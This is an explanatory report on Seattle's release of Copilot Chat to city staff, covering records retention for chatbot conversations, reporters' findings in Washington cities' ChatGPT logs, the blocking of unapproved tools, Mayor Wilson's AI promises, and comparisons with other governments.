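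The same chat window can produce records the city must keep and records it may delete, so any single retention setting will be wrong for some chats. If the city deletes all chats after a month, it may destroy records it must keep. If it keeps everything, which State Archives calls "a strategy for chaos", records staff may have to search through years of trivial chats, such as those asking for help making an email more polite. The city must disclose a requested record that still exists, unless an exemption applies, even if it could lawfully have deleted it earlier. Seattle IT's April report gives no retention period for Copilot chats.

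### One grant letter, two chatbots

Suppose a city employee has to write a letter supporting a nonprofit's application for a state grant. She pastes the state's call for applications into a chatbot and asks for a one-page letter with some local statistics. She then asks for a warmer version, copies it into Word and rewrites about half of it. Her director signs the letter. Six months later, a resident requests every record of how the city produced it.

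The request covers the signed letter, the Word drafts, the call for applications, her two prompts and the chatbot's two replies. Because she used the chatbot to write an official letter, the chat looks more like drafting than brainstorming, so the city should probably keep it with its other records of the letter. Records staff have to find all of this material, remove anything exempt and release the rest.

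If an employee used Copilot Chat with a city sign-in, records staff can search the copy Microsoft saved in the city's email system. If the employee used a personal ChatGPT account, records staff have to ask them to find and export the conversation.

| | Personal ChatGPT account | Copilot Chat with a city sign-in |
|---|---|---|
| Public record if about city business | Yes | Yes |
| Location of the conversation | OpenAI's servers, under the employee's account | The city's email system |
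| Who can search it | The employee | City administrators |
| Who controls how long it lasts | Mainly the employee and OpenAI | The city |
| If the employee leaves | The city has to ask a former employee | The city still controls its copy |

The example resembles a real case in Bellingham, a city north of Seattle. Mayor Kim Lund's assistant gave ChatGPT a state request for proposals and had it write a letter supporting the Lummi Nation's bid for a crime victims coordinator. OPB reported that about half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched the chatbot's text. Reporters could compare the two because the city still had the chat.

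They couldn't do the same for Lund's own chats. She told them she had used ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot, without logging in, so no history remained. She considered the work transitory and said she now logs in. She may have been right about the retention rules, but nobody else can check that without the chats.

### What reporters found in the chat logs

KNKX and Cascade PBS reported the Lummi letter in an investigation published in August 2025. They had asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. The stories focus mostly on Bellingham and Everett because those cities answered fastest and most fully, so the focus isn't evidence that their staff used ChatGPT more than staff elsewhere.

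In most of the logs, employees used ChatGPT for mundane tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarising meeting notes and softening the tone of emails. Others used it for speeches, policy documents and grant applications. One Everett employee used it on large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money, including more than 20 letters of support for other people and organisations to sign. The final application had 23 such letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions.

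Some residents unknowingly received replies written by ChatGPT. In *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, Sanford (2025) describes a Bellingham woman who complained in February 2025 that the city hadn't ploughed her street. An employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but mentioned that crews had been out. The employee added four words to the result and sent it. The woman found the reply dismissive even before reporters told her that ChatGPT had written it. Another employee asked ChatGPT for "a sympathetic response" to an older resident who couldn't afford his utility bills.

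None of the records the reporters reviewed disclosed the use of AI. Washington's interim guidelines for state employees call for a label that gives the model, the exact prompt and the name of the human reviewer. Everett told its staff in 2024 to label AI material meant for public policy decisions. But its mayor later sent a congressman an unlabelled letter urging him to back a bill on police drones. ChatGPT had written the letter from a three-sentence prompt.

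From 1 February 2027, a new state law (HB 1170) will require government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with certain AI systems, according to MRSC. The requirement may not cover an email that an employee copies from a chatbot and sends under her own name.

The logs also offer some support for the rule of keeping a human in the loop. ChatGPT produced fabricated passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that doesn't exist. It described 29 public comments to an Everett planner as showing "significant concerns" about rapid development, but the planner read them as mostly favourable to more housing. Staff caught these mistakes. Sanford found that they had corrected most of the errors in drafts of official documents, though the logs are less useful for counting errors that nobody noticed.

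Staff were less careful with confidential material. Records officers had to redact personnel information, code for tracking homeless encampments and a detective's chat about an open case. Redaction hides the information from the person requesting the record, but the employee has already given it to an outside company.

One set of ChatGPT logs led the city of Bellingham to open an investigation. According to NWPB's *Unpacked* (2026), an employee in charge of replacing the city's utility billing software had asked ChatGPT for help tilting the selection towards a preferred vendor. KNKX reported in January 2026 that the city had not yet found the employee responsible for wrongdoing.

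Seattle was slower to respond to the reporters' request. Sanford reported that the city was still releasing logs in instalments in September 2025. The examples that KNKX later published were fairly tame. One employee wanted a request for state funding to sound "more persuasive", and another wanted a fun out-of-office message. The logs prove that unapproved use happened, but its extent is unclear because KNKX did not report how many Seattle employees appeared in them.

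Two police cases add to that evidence. PubliCola obtained records showing that a police communications employee used ChatGPT to rewrite a published blog post about a nuisance motel, and Perplexity, an AI search tool, for other documents. Seattle IT confirmed that neither tool was approved. The rewrite was a sample, so it doesn't prove that the department published AI text. In the other case, after an August 2024 complaint about ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools in internal reports, a sergeant acknowledged using AI but denied entering sensitive information, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

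### The end of Seattle's ChatGPT trial

Seattle IT tried running ChatGPT under its own control, which can avoid some of the problems with personal accounts. It said the trial ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The setup involved linking ChatGPT to Microsoft Purview, software that organisations use to retain, search and protect their data. The link mattered more for ChatGPT, which runs outside the city's Microsoft system, than for Copilot Chat, which already saves its conversations there.

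Seattle IT concluded that ChatGPT, its integration with Purview and a pay-as-you-go arrangement in the government version of Microsoft 365 did not meet the required compliance standards. On 10 February 2026 city leaders agreed to halt the trial indefinitely, citing state and city rules on handling data. In its report, the department didn't specify which function was missing, but it gave the reason for the halt as "public records and compliance risks", so the city may have been unable to retain or search the chats reliably.

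The trial may never have reached regular use. Seattle IT wrote that a restart would involve "finalizing configuration and onboarding pilot users", which suggests at least some testers were still waiting for access.

The April report describes the trial as "paused" in its section on training and "Cancelled" in its list of pilots. The practical difference is small. Seattle IT kept the training and governance material for future use and said the city might reconsider the trial once the product had the required security capabilities, but it set no date. The trial had not restarted when the report was published on 1 April.

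Seattle approved Copilot Chat and halted the use of ChatGPT largely because of what happens to conversations afterwards. This doesn't mean ChatGPT gave worse answers. Microsoft built Copilot's basic chatbot on a model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### Finding and blocking unapproved tools

Seattle IT also tested software that looks for AI tools in use without city approval. It detected 38 of at least 56 such tools, or at most 68%. The department considered the software useful as one of several layers of protection, and in April it was still deciding whether to adopt it. The report doesn't name the product, but it may have been Darwin AI, which the City of Seattle listed among the technologies it reviewed in late 2025.

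Fifty-six tools is a lot compared with the 22 approved AI products in active use at the time, but the count doesn't show how many employees used them. Thousands could have used ChatGPT every day, or a few dozen could each have tried one tool once. Seattle IT published neither the list nor the number of users, and it didn't explain how it identified the tools that the software missed.

Finding every unapproved tool would be difficult with any product. An analysis cited by Thomson Reuters found that conventional network monitoring can miss unapproved AI. For example, an AI feature inside a program the city already allows may look like that program's ordinary traffic. Seattle IT planned to combine several methods, including software on employees' devices and checks on who signs in to what. It expected preventing inappropriate use to be "both crucial and difficult".

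The test led Seattle IT to plan new rules for the city's firewall, which controls the connections between its network and the internet. The department said the rules would start blocking unauthorised AI services in the second quarter of 2026. It announced this on 1 April, while Copilot Chat was still on hold for most employees and before Wilson paired its release with a block in May.

The city has not published a list of the tools it blocks. In her letter, published by the Seattle Office of the Mayor, Wilson described them as "generally available AI tools" that the city had not fully reviewed and approved. ChatGPT and Perplexity fit that description, but the letter names no products. In early June, the City of Seattle's public AI page had no list either.

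The exceptions are just as unclear. Approved products should still work, such as Otter.ai, which police and the Office of Police Accountability use to transcribe interviews. Some approvals in the April list apply only to particular departments. The human resources department could use Grammarly, while a police official had said officers were cautioned against it. The police were also exploring Claude as a replacement for two tools that had disappointed them, and a trial would presumably need an exemption from a general block. The city's AI rules include an "exception review process", but Seattle IT hasn't said whether employees can use it to get a website unblocked.

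A firewall can stop an employee from opening ChatGPT on the city's network, but not on her own phone over a mobile connection. Pasting in a long document would be harder on the phone, which helps protect privacy. But if she retypes her question there, the city has no copy of the chat and no trace of the visit.

### Does withholding an approved tool push staff to unapproved ones?

The main argument against the decision to hold back Copilot Chat is that employees would use unapproved chatbots instead. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

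Seattle's chat logs show that some employees wanted a chatbot enough to use one without authorisation. The logs all date from before Wilson took office, so they can't show whether the pause led anyone to do so. ChatGPT had been available for more than three years by February 2026, and the pause lasted about ten weeks, so the pause can explain only a small part of the city's unapproved AI use.

Surveys suggest that bans alone don't work well. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, cites an October 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers by the software company Software AG. Half were using AI tools their employer had not approved, and 48% said they wouldn't stop even if the employer banned them. These workers were predicting their own behaviour, and the survey didn't measure what they did under an actual ban. Someone who would ignore a ban might also keep using ChatGPT after getting Copilot,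 especially if they already pay for ChatGPT or prefer its answers.

Copilot Chat can't replace everything on a list of 56 tools. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot to polish emails could easily switch to Copilot Chat, but someone who uses an unapproved service to transcribe meetings or make videos would need a different approved product.

Seattle had the conditions for a much better test of whether an approved tool draws people away from unapproved ones. From September 2025, about 500 employees had Copilot Chat and more than 13,000 did not. If the city's network records showed visits to ChatGPT falling among the 500 but not among colleagues in similar jobs, that would be good evidence that it does. Seattle IT has not published such a comparison.

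Offering Copilot Chat would still help even if only some employees switched from personal accounts, because records staff can find conversations in the city's system without relying on an employee's memory or honesty. That is a good reason to release an approved chatbot before blocking other tools, or at the same time. It is a weaker reason to object to a ten-week delay, unless the city had started blocking other tools while most employees still had no approved alternative.

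## How the pause ended and what has followed

Wilson ended the pause on 4 May 2026 with an open letter on her blog. From that day every city employee could use Copilot Chat, and the city would block AI tools it had not reviewed and approved. Seattle IT had planned both steps before the letter. Most of the letter was about what Wilson still intended to do, and seven months later there is little public evidence of progress on those plans.

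### What the release meant for employees

Wilson allowed employees to use the chatbot for "day-to-day tasks" and added few new rules. In the letter, which the Seattle Office of the Mayor published, she wrote that employees "will not be required to use this new tool" and that the city would encourage "continual training". She announced no change to the AI Policy, so its rules for staff still applied.

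Copilot use was probably voluntary under Harrell's plan too, since Seattle IT had described the rollout in April as giving employees "an AI chatbot option". The written assurance is still useful because an employee whose manager asks why she isn't using Copilot can point to the mayor's letter. It protects her less well against indirect pressure. If colleagues with the chatbot answer 40 emails a day and she answers 30, her manager may complain about the 30 without mentioning Copilot.

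Wilson also did not require employees to take a course to get access. During the trial, the city's proof of value test had called for teaching every user the city's responsible AI principles. Users had to do less in the wider release, though it reached far more people, many of them less interested in AI than the testers.

Seattle IT already planned to start blocking unapproved AI tools in the second quarter. If Wilson had kept Copilot Chat on hold into the summer, the city might have cut off ChatGPT while most employees had no approved chatbot to replace it. That risk may have added some pressure to end the pause, though no official gave it as a reason.

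### Wilson's argument and her conditions

Wilson expected objections from people who thought the city should not use AI at all. She said refusing would not stop people from using these tools, keep Seattle innovative, or help the city meet its duties on privacy, transparency and records.

The city's ChatGPT logs and the state's records rules support much of this and are reasons to offer some approved chatbot, but they don't show that Copilot Chat improves the city's work. Wilson relied on the testers' favourable reports for that.

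Her argument is also slightly at odds with the block. If refusing AI doesn't stop people from using it, a firewall won't stop all of them either. Offering Copilot Chat and blocking other services make sense together if Copilot Chat is good enough that most employees won't bother to get around the block. The city could check this by comparing how often staff tried to reach blocked services before and after 4 May.

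The rest of Wilson's case was about who gains from AI. She compared AI with Boeing's aircraft and Microsoft's PC software, which changed the world and also brought jobs and wealth to the Seattle area. She wanted to keep the costs of AI from falling on the public and its benefits from going entirely into private hands. Both could happen if, for example, data centres raised residents' power bills while their owners kept the profits.

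She attached conditions on jobs, bias and the environment, but they are general:

- **Jobs:** She wanted staff to have "peace of mind" that the tools would not take their jobs. She did not say whether this covers a vacancy that a department leaves unfilled because Copilot saves its staff time.
- **Bias:** She named social safety nets as an area where AI could make bias worse, and made the AI Officer responsible for keeping uses in line with the city's values.
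- **Environment:** Sustainability is among those values, but Wilson set no limit on the energy the city's AI tools may use and gave no estimate of it.

Wilson's letter does not mention accuracy, although the city's AI principles include "validity and reliability" and the testers had noticed occasional errors. The principle still applies, because she presented her list of values as partial. But the letter was probably the most widely read thing the city had published about Copilot Chat, so it would have been a good place to tell 13,000 people to check what the chatbot writes.

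Wilson did raise the deeper worry that AI might impair "our ability to write and even to think". She planned to discuss cognitive decline and other effects with experts from around the country. A city can reasonably release a drafting tool while it studies such effects, but it needs to measure how well employees write and check documents before they have all had the tool for a year, or it will have little to compare later results with. Wilson's letter contains no plan for such measurements.

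### What she promised beyond Copilot

Wilson's other promises have loose timetables:

- Over the next year, her team would identify and speed up uses of AI that fit the city's values. Her example was faster permits.
- Alongside that work, the city would build a public AI register and an AI hub.
- Over "the next several years", it would develop an audit process based on work in the European Union.
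- Over four years, it would keep developing its internal AI policy. Possible subjects included limits on AI in hiring, effects on artists, and further protections for workers, consumers and the environment.
- With no date attached, it would create "infrastructure" to give workers and residents a voice in long-term decisions about AI.

Part of this programme is due in May 2030, four years after the letter. Wilson's current term ends a few months earlier, so voters will have to judge her on that part before it is due.

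She promised little on hiring, writing only that the city was exploring "guardrails". The AI Policy already restricts AI in hiring, so new limits would matter only if they went further. For example, the city could require a recruiter to read every application, or it could tell applicants when software has ranked them.

The promise to workers is also vague, because "infrastructure" could mean a seat for the unions on the workgroup that approves AI trials or just a yearly listening session. A seat would give the unions a say before a trial starts, which is much more than a listening session would give them.

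Wilson had separately announced first steps on data centres the week before, to address what the City of Seattle's *Mayor Wilson releases vision for AI that enhances human flourishing* calls "public concern". In the letter, she cited the centres' demands for power and infrastructure and their effects on the environment, affordability, equity and health as reasons for a specific policy.

### What a register and an audit would contain

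Wilson described the register as a public list that explains the basics of how the city's AI tools work and which policies govern them. The hub would list and link to the tools in use. Seattle IT already has much of the material in an appendix to its April report, which gives each product's name, department, type and status, and briefly describes its purpose.

One entry covers Placer.ai, which estimates visitor numbers from anonymised mobile phone location data. Three departments use it, including Seattle Parks and Recreation. The entry gives a rough reason for buying the estimates but omits how accurate they are, how long the company keeps the data and whom to ask about it. A good register would include those details, though Wilson promised only the basics.

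A register of tools works best for software with one job, so it would be less informative about Copilot Chat. The entry could list drafting and summarising as uses, but a resident could not learn from it whether the chatbot drafted the reply to her complaint. She would have to rely on the city's disclosure rule, whose threshold is undefined.

The audit would cover generative AI products before the city buys them, during the purchase and while staff use them. Wilson wanted it to set "strong labor and other standards". She did not name the European work she had in mind, but the obvious candidate is the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that could do more harm.

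In such an audit of a tool like Copilot Chat, auditors might first ask whose work the tool would change and whether those employees had been consulted. During purchasing, they could examine the vendor's terms on data and its evidence on bias. Once staff were using the tool, the auditors could run the accuracy check missing from the published results of the 2025 trial.

Seattle already has a procedure that does part of this. When a privacy review flags a project as high-risk, the city may require a privacy and AI impact assessment, and it has committed to publishing all of them. For example, the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of Corti Assistant, an app that transcribes conversations between emergency medical crews and patients. The trial was due to start in August and run for at least six months.

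Crew members correct the app's transcript before a language model picks out the medically relevant details. The crew then checks those details and pastes them into the patient's record. Patients can refuse the transcription, and crews may use the app only on devices the city manages. The vendor does not train its models on the data. These safeguards are more specific than those Wilson gave for Copilot Chat.

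The assessment also shows why an outside check would help. Crews are to tell patients that none of their information will be "stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists". A patient who heard this would probably assume that her words never reached the vendor, but the department writes that the vendor stores and processes the data in its own cloud and deletes it afterwards. An auditor could ask the department to correct the script before crews read it.

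The department running a project fills in the assessment form itself, and none of the form's eight section headings mentions jobs or working conditions. Wilson's audit would therefore add the most if someone outside the department carried it out and it covered the effect on employees.

### The AI Officer was already there

Lisa Qian started as Seattle's AI Officer in December 2025, under Harrell, as Andrews (2025) reported at the time in *Seattle appoints first city AI officer*. Some later coverage gave the impression that Wilson's letter created the post. The same journalist wrote in *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff* (Andrews, 2026) that the city "will create" the role. Wilson's wording probably caused the confusion. She wrote that Seattle IT "has established" the position, then described what "the new City AI Officer" would do, without naming Qian.

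Qian was still City AI Officer in the summer, according to the agenda for the 11 August meeting of the city's volunteer Community Technology Advisory Board (2026).

Wilson did add a public side to the job by calling the officer "a public point of accountability" for the city's AI data governance. This could help residents, who would otherwise have to work out which of 39 departments to ask about an AI tool. It also puts Qian in a slightly awkward position because she works for Seattle IT, which sponsored, tested and evaluated Copilot Chat. She may have to answer publicly for her own boss's decisions.

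### Harrell's programme and Wilson's letter compared

Harrell's AI Plan came with a policy that binds staff, whereas Wilson wrote a letter about her aims and left the policy in place. The table compares her letter with the programme she inherited, including the policy and Seattle IT's plans for carrying it out.

| Subject | Inherited programme | Wilson's letter | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | All employees from late February 2026 | All employees from 4 May 2026; use voluntary | Mainly the date |
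| Unapproved AI tools | Against the rules; Seattle IT planned to block them from the second quarter | Blocked from 4 May | Release and block on the same day |
| Jobs | Protect jobs, work with unions | Tools should not take jobs; a voice for workers | Mostly emphasis so far |
| Checks on tools | Security and privacy review, proof of value | The same checks, plus an audit process | The audit |
| Public information | A list of AI software and pilots on the city's website | Register and hub | More explanation for residents |
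| Permits | An early priority; halve processing times | Speed up uses such as permitting | Very little |
| Hiring | No decisions by AI alone; impact assessment for screening | Further limits under study | Undecided |
| Environment | Sustainability among the AI principles | Sustainability, plus steps on data centres | More weight on data centres |
| Local economy | Support AI start-ups | Support "responsible" AI development | Emphasis |

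The pause delayed the release and gave Wilson time to attach her own assurances, but Seattle IT had already called the chatbot ready in February. No published safeguard for Copilot Chat can clearly be traced to the extra weeks, though the city may have improved its procedures without announcing it.

Faster permits are the best example of a promise the city was already working on. The Council had already budgeted $750,000 for an AI permitting tool, including $250,000 a year for subscriptions and integration. Harrell had also proposed $800,000 for a Permitting Accountability and Customer Trust programme, which the Council cut by $50,000, according to the city's adopted budget. His spokesperson described AI as part of the city's "most concerted effort to date to reduce permitting time", according to PubliCola's *Council Takes Up Harrell’s “Inherently Unsustainable” Budget* (2025).

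By April 2026 the AI parts of that second programme mostly covered languages and virtual agents for overflow calls to the city's contact centre. Seattle was also preparing to test Archistar, which checks building designs against local codes, and had a University of Washington prototype that looks for contradictions in state and city rules. Wilson could still make a real difference by getting one of these tools into regular use.

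Wilson and Harrell both supported the AI industry but differed in emphasis. Wilson praised the region's more than 400 AI companies and named AI House, where Harrell had launched his AI plan, as one of Seattle's strengths. The Seattle Office of the Mayor had presented Harrell's plan as a way to make the city a national leader in responsible AI. Wilson kept that ambition but put more stress on how the benefits and burdens would be shared. This could affect later choices, such as whether to buy a tool that saves money by reducing staff, but it made no visible difference to the version of Copilot Chat that employees received.

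### The record since May

The city did release Copilot Chat, as Sanford reported for KNKX. It is much harder to find out how the release has gone.

Seattle IT's second and third AI reports to the Council were due on 1 July and 1 October, but searches found only the first report, from April. The department may well have filed the others, but without them the rollout is harder to judge from outside. The second report was supposed to include the detailed 2026 costs that the first left out.

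No usage figures for Copilot Chat have turned up either. Qian may have presented some on 11 August, when the advisory board gave her 30 minutes for an "AI Overview and City Usage Update", but a search did not find the minutes. Even a count of weekly users would help, because the city's limited training would be a much bigger problem if 8,000 employees used the chatbot than if 2,000 did, which would be a minority of desk workers.

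Before the letter, Seattle IT had told the Council that it would publish its list of AI software and pilots online in the second quarter. On 3 June, with almost four weeks of that quarter left, the city's AI page had neither a register nor a hub, and it still presented Harrell's AI Plan as the city's approach. A later search found no live register. Under Wilson's timetable, the register won't be clearly late until May 2027.

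The audit has a longer timetable, and there is no sign of it yet. The City of Seattle news site lists 12 posts from Seattle IT's blog between 24 September and 23 November 2026, and no title refers to the audit, the register or Copilot. Titles are weak evidence, but the department would probably have announced a finished audit process or a new public register.

Wilson has appointed Shannon Smith to the city's top technology job, and praised her "deep experience in AI" in Seattle IT's announcement. GeekWire reported that Smith was a senior IT manager for the city from 2014 to 2017 and later worked on technology for neighbouring Bellevue. She had no official part in the release decision, which came a month before she arrived, but her department will have to do much of the work on the remaining promises.

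#### The 2027-2028 budget

No AI item has turned up in Wilson's proposed 2027-2028 budget, but a search did not find Seattle IT's chapter, which could include AI spending. Copilot Chat would not necessarily need a budget item anyway. Wilson's budget announcement, written by Dalgetty, puts shelter, public safety, food and affordable housing first. It also includes help with permits, but from a person, a new Housing Ombud who would guide affordable housing developers through the process.

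Wilson's proposed budget would eliminate 128 full-time positions, 15 of them filled, to help close a deficit she put at $175 million when she took office. That is under 1% of the city's positions. She attributed the cuts to the deficit, and there is no evidence that Copilot Chat played any part, so they don't show that she broke her promise.

They do show how hard the promise would be to enforce. Suppose a department loses a vacant clerk position and copes because the remaining clerks draft letters faster with Copilot. Nobody has lost a job to AI, but the city employs one fewer person than it otherwise would. To tell whether AI played a part in a cut, the city would have to record why it cut each position and what happened to the work.

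Wilson may return to these questions in the spring. On 18 September she signed an executive order creating a team from several departments to make city government more effective. *Wilson Seeks to Clean House Ahead of First Budget Rollout* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the team's possible topics include modern technology and judging budgets by results, and that its recommendations are due by 30 March 2027. "We really need to show that we can deliver", Wilson told Sundberg. A proper evaluation of Copilot Chat would fit those topics, if the team chooses to do one.

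### Reactions to the release

Neither early coverage of the release nor the city's press release shows whether employees or unions welcomed or opposed the decision. Andrews quoted only Wilson, and Sanford's short written item quoted nobody. The press release consisted mostly of passages from the letter.

Before submitting the April report, Seattle IT consulted the offices of Council President Joy Hollingsworth and Alexis Mercedes Rinck, the lead sponsor of the request for reports, about the report's contents and a presentation to committee. Those talks took place while Copilot Chat was still on hold for most staff, so they are evidence that the Council was interested in the city's AI work, but not that it supported the release.

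When Harrell launched his plan in 2025, Sundberg reported concerns about the ethics of AI in public services, its effects on public workers and its environmental harm. In the letter, Wilson acknowledged all three at length. The union PROTEC17, whose director had worried about job cuts, got a public assurance from the mayor, but it was not contractually binding.

Emily Bender had asked the city to specify what it intended to automate and who was accountable. Wilson named a public point of accountability, but the phrase "day-to-day tasks" is too vague to show what the city intended to automate.

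## How other governments handled the same choice

San Francisco gave its staff Copilot Chat almost ten months before Seattle did, and Portland, Oregon, gave it to most of its staff a few weeks before Seattle. By comparison, Seattle's delay of about ten weeks looks fairly ordinary. It is hard to tell whether the delay did any good or harm, because the results these governments report are mostly users' estimates of the time they saved.

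| Government | What staff could use | Who, and from when | Main rule for staff | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Copilot Chat | All employees, 4 May 2026 | A person reviews output before official use; other tools need approval | 2.5 hours a week on average, from 185 survey responses |
| San Francisco | Copilot Chat | Nearly 30,000 employees, 14 July 2025 | Staff answer for anything they use or share | Up to 5 hours a week, from testers before the release |
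| Portland | Copilot Chat | Employees outside the police, April 2026 | Staff verify and approve AI text | None found |
| Everett | Copilot | City staff, 2025 | Use Copilot instead of ChatGPT | None found |
| Bellingham | ChatGPT and other chatbots | City staff, by 2025 | More permissive than Everett | None found |
| North Dakota | Copilot Chat, plus the paid product where an agency buys it | State employees with a Microsoft 365 licence | A person reviews AI-assisted work before it reaches the public | 5 to 6 hours a month on average |

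### San Francisco released it to everyone

San Francisco, whose workforce is more than twice the size of Seattle's, made the same choice as Harrell. Mayor Daniel Lurie opened Copilot Chat to nearly 30,000 employees on 14 July 2025 (date from the trade publication Smart Cities Dive). As in Seattle, the chatbot came with the city's existing Microsoft licence at no extra cost. It ran in the government version of Microsoft's cloud, on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

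More than 2,000 San Francisco employees had tested generative AI for six months beforehand, apparently from September 2024 to February 2025. They made up about 7% of the city's workforce, compared with under 4% in Seattle's trial. They mostly used AI for email, project planning, research and summaries. San Francisco reported gains of "up to" five hours a week, so the average might be well below Seattle's 2.5 hours.

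The trial may also have included tools other than Copilot Chat. Smart Cities Dive wrote that the testers used "the technology", meaning Copilot, but the city's announcement refers to "generative AI tools". If some testers used other products, the five-hour figure is weaker evidence for Copilot Chat, the product the city released.

San Francisco seems to have prepared more of its staff. About a tenth of its workforce, more than 3,000 employees, took part in training during the trial, compared with about 2% for Seattle IT's live sessions. San Francisco then added a five-week campaign of workshops and office hours, and courses from InnovateUS, a nonprofit that trains public servants. Government Technology's *San Francisco Gives Thousands of City Staffers AI Access* reports that the city was launching the training together with the tool, so many employees would have had the chatbot before they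 were trained, as in Seattle.

The city had updated its AI guidelines on 8 July, six days before the release. The guidelines make employees accountable for whatever they use or share, however they produced it. This avoids one of Seattle's problems, because responsibility doesn't depend on whether AI wrote a "substantive" part of a text. But residents may still not know whether AI was involved.

San Francisco relied partly on an AI Transparency Ordinance and a public inventory. The city planned to start publishing departments' answers about their AI tools on 18 July, four days after it released its chatbot. In Seattle, Wilson promised a similar register in May 2026 and gave her team a year to build it. San Francisco's example suggests that a city can publish a basic inventory around the time it releases a chatbot, at least if it has already asked departments for the information.

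Political pressure in San Francisco also favoured adoption. In June 2025 the Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents that examines local government, criticised City Hall for putting too much emphasis on guardrails and too little on thoughtful use. Lurie could present a quick release as a response to that criticism. In Seattle, Wilson had to consider union concerns, a large deficit and a new administration.

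San Francisco took almost as long as Seattle to go from trial to release. If its trial ended in February 2025, the release came about four and a half months later. Seattle's trial ended in November 2025, and its release came about five months later, including the pause. Harrell's schedule would have shortened that gap to three months.

### Portland released it, then considered a freeze

Portland allowed staff to use Copilot Chat in April 2026, while Seattle's rollout was still on hold. The city has about 7,500 employees, according to a notice in the City of Portland's *Voting record*. Elected officials, contractors and authorised third parties could also use the chatbot, but the Police Bureau could not.

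Wilson could have chosen this kind of partial release. Portland's experience suggests that such a limit is hard to maintain. *Portland police are banned from using AI* (Kaye, 2026), a report for the newspaper Street Roots, uses public records to show that police and city technology staff met at least eight times about Copilot between May and September. Participants concluded in August that "Copilot at Police is feasible" and planned a trial that could lead to full deployment, with more than 1,000 possible users. The technology bureau expected to pay for the first year, so the project evidently had costs even though Copilot Chat has no added licence fee.

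The headline is harsher than the evidence supports. Planning a trial is different from using a prohibited tool, and the police told Kaye that the project was in a discovery phase. They wanted to know whether Copilot could help with staff shortages and a growing workload. The meetings could have been the start of a proper review, but the city had told the public in April that police were excluded, and residents learned of the plans through a reporter's records request.

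Treating police separately makes sense because a mistake in a witness summary can affect a prosecution, and Kaye cites allegations that British officers used Copilot inappropriately in criminal investigations. Seattle's release covered "City employees" with no published exception for police, so on paper it was broader than Portland's.

#### What the freeze would do

Three weeks after Kaye's report, Portland Council President Jamie Dunphy proposed that the city stop buying or introducing new AI. He argued that the city could not yet protect residents' personal data and civil rights, and told OPB's Alex Zielinski that "we just need a year to get our house in order" (*Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software*, 2026).

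The Council had created a Data and Privacy Office to oversee how the city handles data, but the city had not hired anyone to run it. Dunphy based most of his case on this vacancy. In a statement published as Z100 Portland's *Portland City Council To Consider AI Pause* (2026), he said that the office could not review technology contracts. He added that his staff had spent a year asking how the city's internal AI reviews worked and had found the guardrails unsatisfactory.

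City spokesperson Alison Perkins told OPB that every new AI tool goes through a review, and that riskier tools get more scrutiny of their security and data protection. Dunphy doubted that all bureaus followed the rules consistently. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether Portland's administration can be trusted to follow the city's own rules. The police meetings give Dunphy's doubts some support, because the technology bureau was helping to plan and pay for a use that the city had publicly ruled out.

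McNamara (2026), in *Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review*, sets out the main terms of the draft:

- The freeze would last until 31 December 2027 unless the Council extended it.
- It could end earlier if the city certified the privacy office as operable and the Council passed AI legislation.
- Existing AI contracts could run to the end of their current terms.
- Cybersecurity tools would be exempt, as would basic functions that the city can't separate from its software, such as spam filters and spell check.

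Under Portland's proposed moratorium, the city would need a specific exemption from the Council to renew current AI pilots, according to OPB. One police pilot uses AI to search suspects' files for child sexual abuse material. Dunphy said the pilot could continue within its existing scope but could not expand to, for example, retail theft, according to *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026), an unsigned article on the local news site The Portland Focal.

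Employees who already had Copilot Chat would probably keep it, because the draft targets new and expanded uses. Giving it to 1,000 police users would probably count as an expansion. The city was still working out the conditions for police use in late November, so the freeze could block police access for a year or more.

The draft covers "implementation" as well as procurement. A freeze on purchases alone would miss a tool like Copilot Chat, which a city can turn on without buying anything. A harder problem arises when the vendor changes a product already in use, as Microsoft did when it gave Copilot Chat access to the whole Outlook inbox. Portland would have to decide whether such a change is an expanded use, and whether it could switch off the new feature without losing the rest.

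#### The hearing on 2 December

The Council took up the proposal on 2 December and spent about 55 minutes on it, according to the agenda in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). Windowbox links three other ordinances from that agenda to records of their passage but links the moratorium to the proposal, which suggests the Council did not finally adopt the freeze that day. It is unclear whether members amended it, rejected it or postponed the decision.

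Oregon set rules for state employees' use of Copilot in a policy that took effect on 16 June (State of Oregon, 2026). The policy covers both Copilot Chat and the paid product. In September, Governor Tina Kotek ordered a statewide framework for assessing AI that the state might buy. Dunphy cited her order in support of his freeze, although Oregon had not stopped its own employees from using Copilot at the time.

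### Everett and Bellingham

Everett and Bellingham are closer comparisons in one respect, because they fall under the same Washington records laws as Seattle. In 2025 Everett steered its staff to Copilot, while Bellingham, the other main subject of the chat-log investigation, took a more permissive approach.

*Is your mayor using ChatGPT?*, an article from the journalism institute Poynter, reports that Bellingham used ChatGPT to help write its draft AI policy. Officials typically read a policy line by line before they adopt it, so they have a decent chance of catching an invented rule. An email to one resident about an unploughed street gets much less attention.

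Everett's choice should make its chats easier to find when someone requests them. Poynter mentions that the reporter obtained logs from Microsoft Copilot as well as ChatGPT, so at least some Copilot chats have been released through a public-records request.

None of this shows that Everett's staff wrote better letters, made fewer mistakes or gave up ChatGPT. A search found no newer account of either city's rules, so this comparison describes 2025, and either city may have changed its rules since. The best way to update it would be to repeat the records requests for the same departments a year later. If ChatGPT use had fallen much further in Everett than in Bellingham, Seattle would have some evidence that offering one approved chatbot works.

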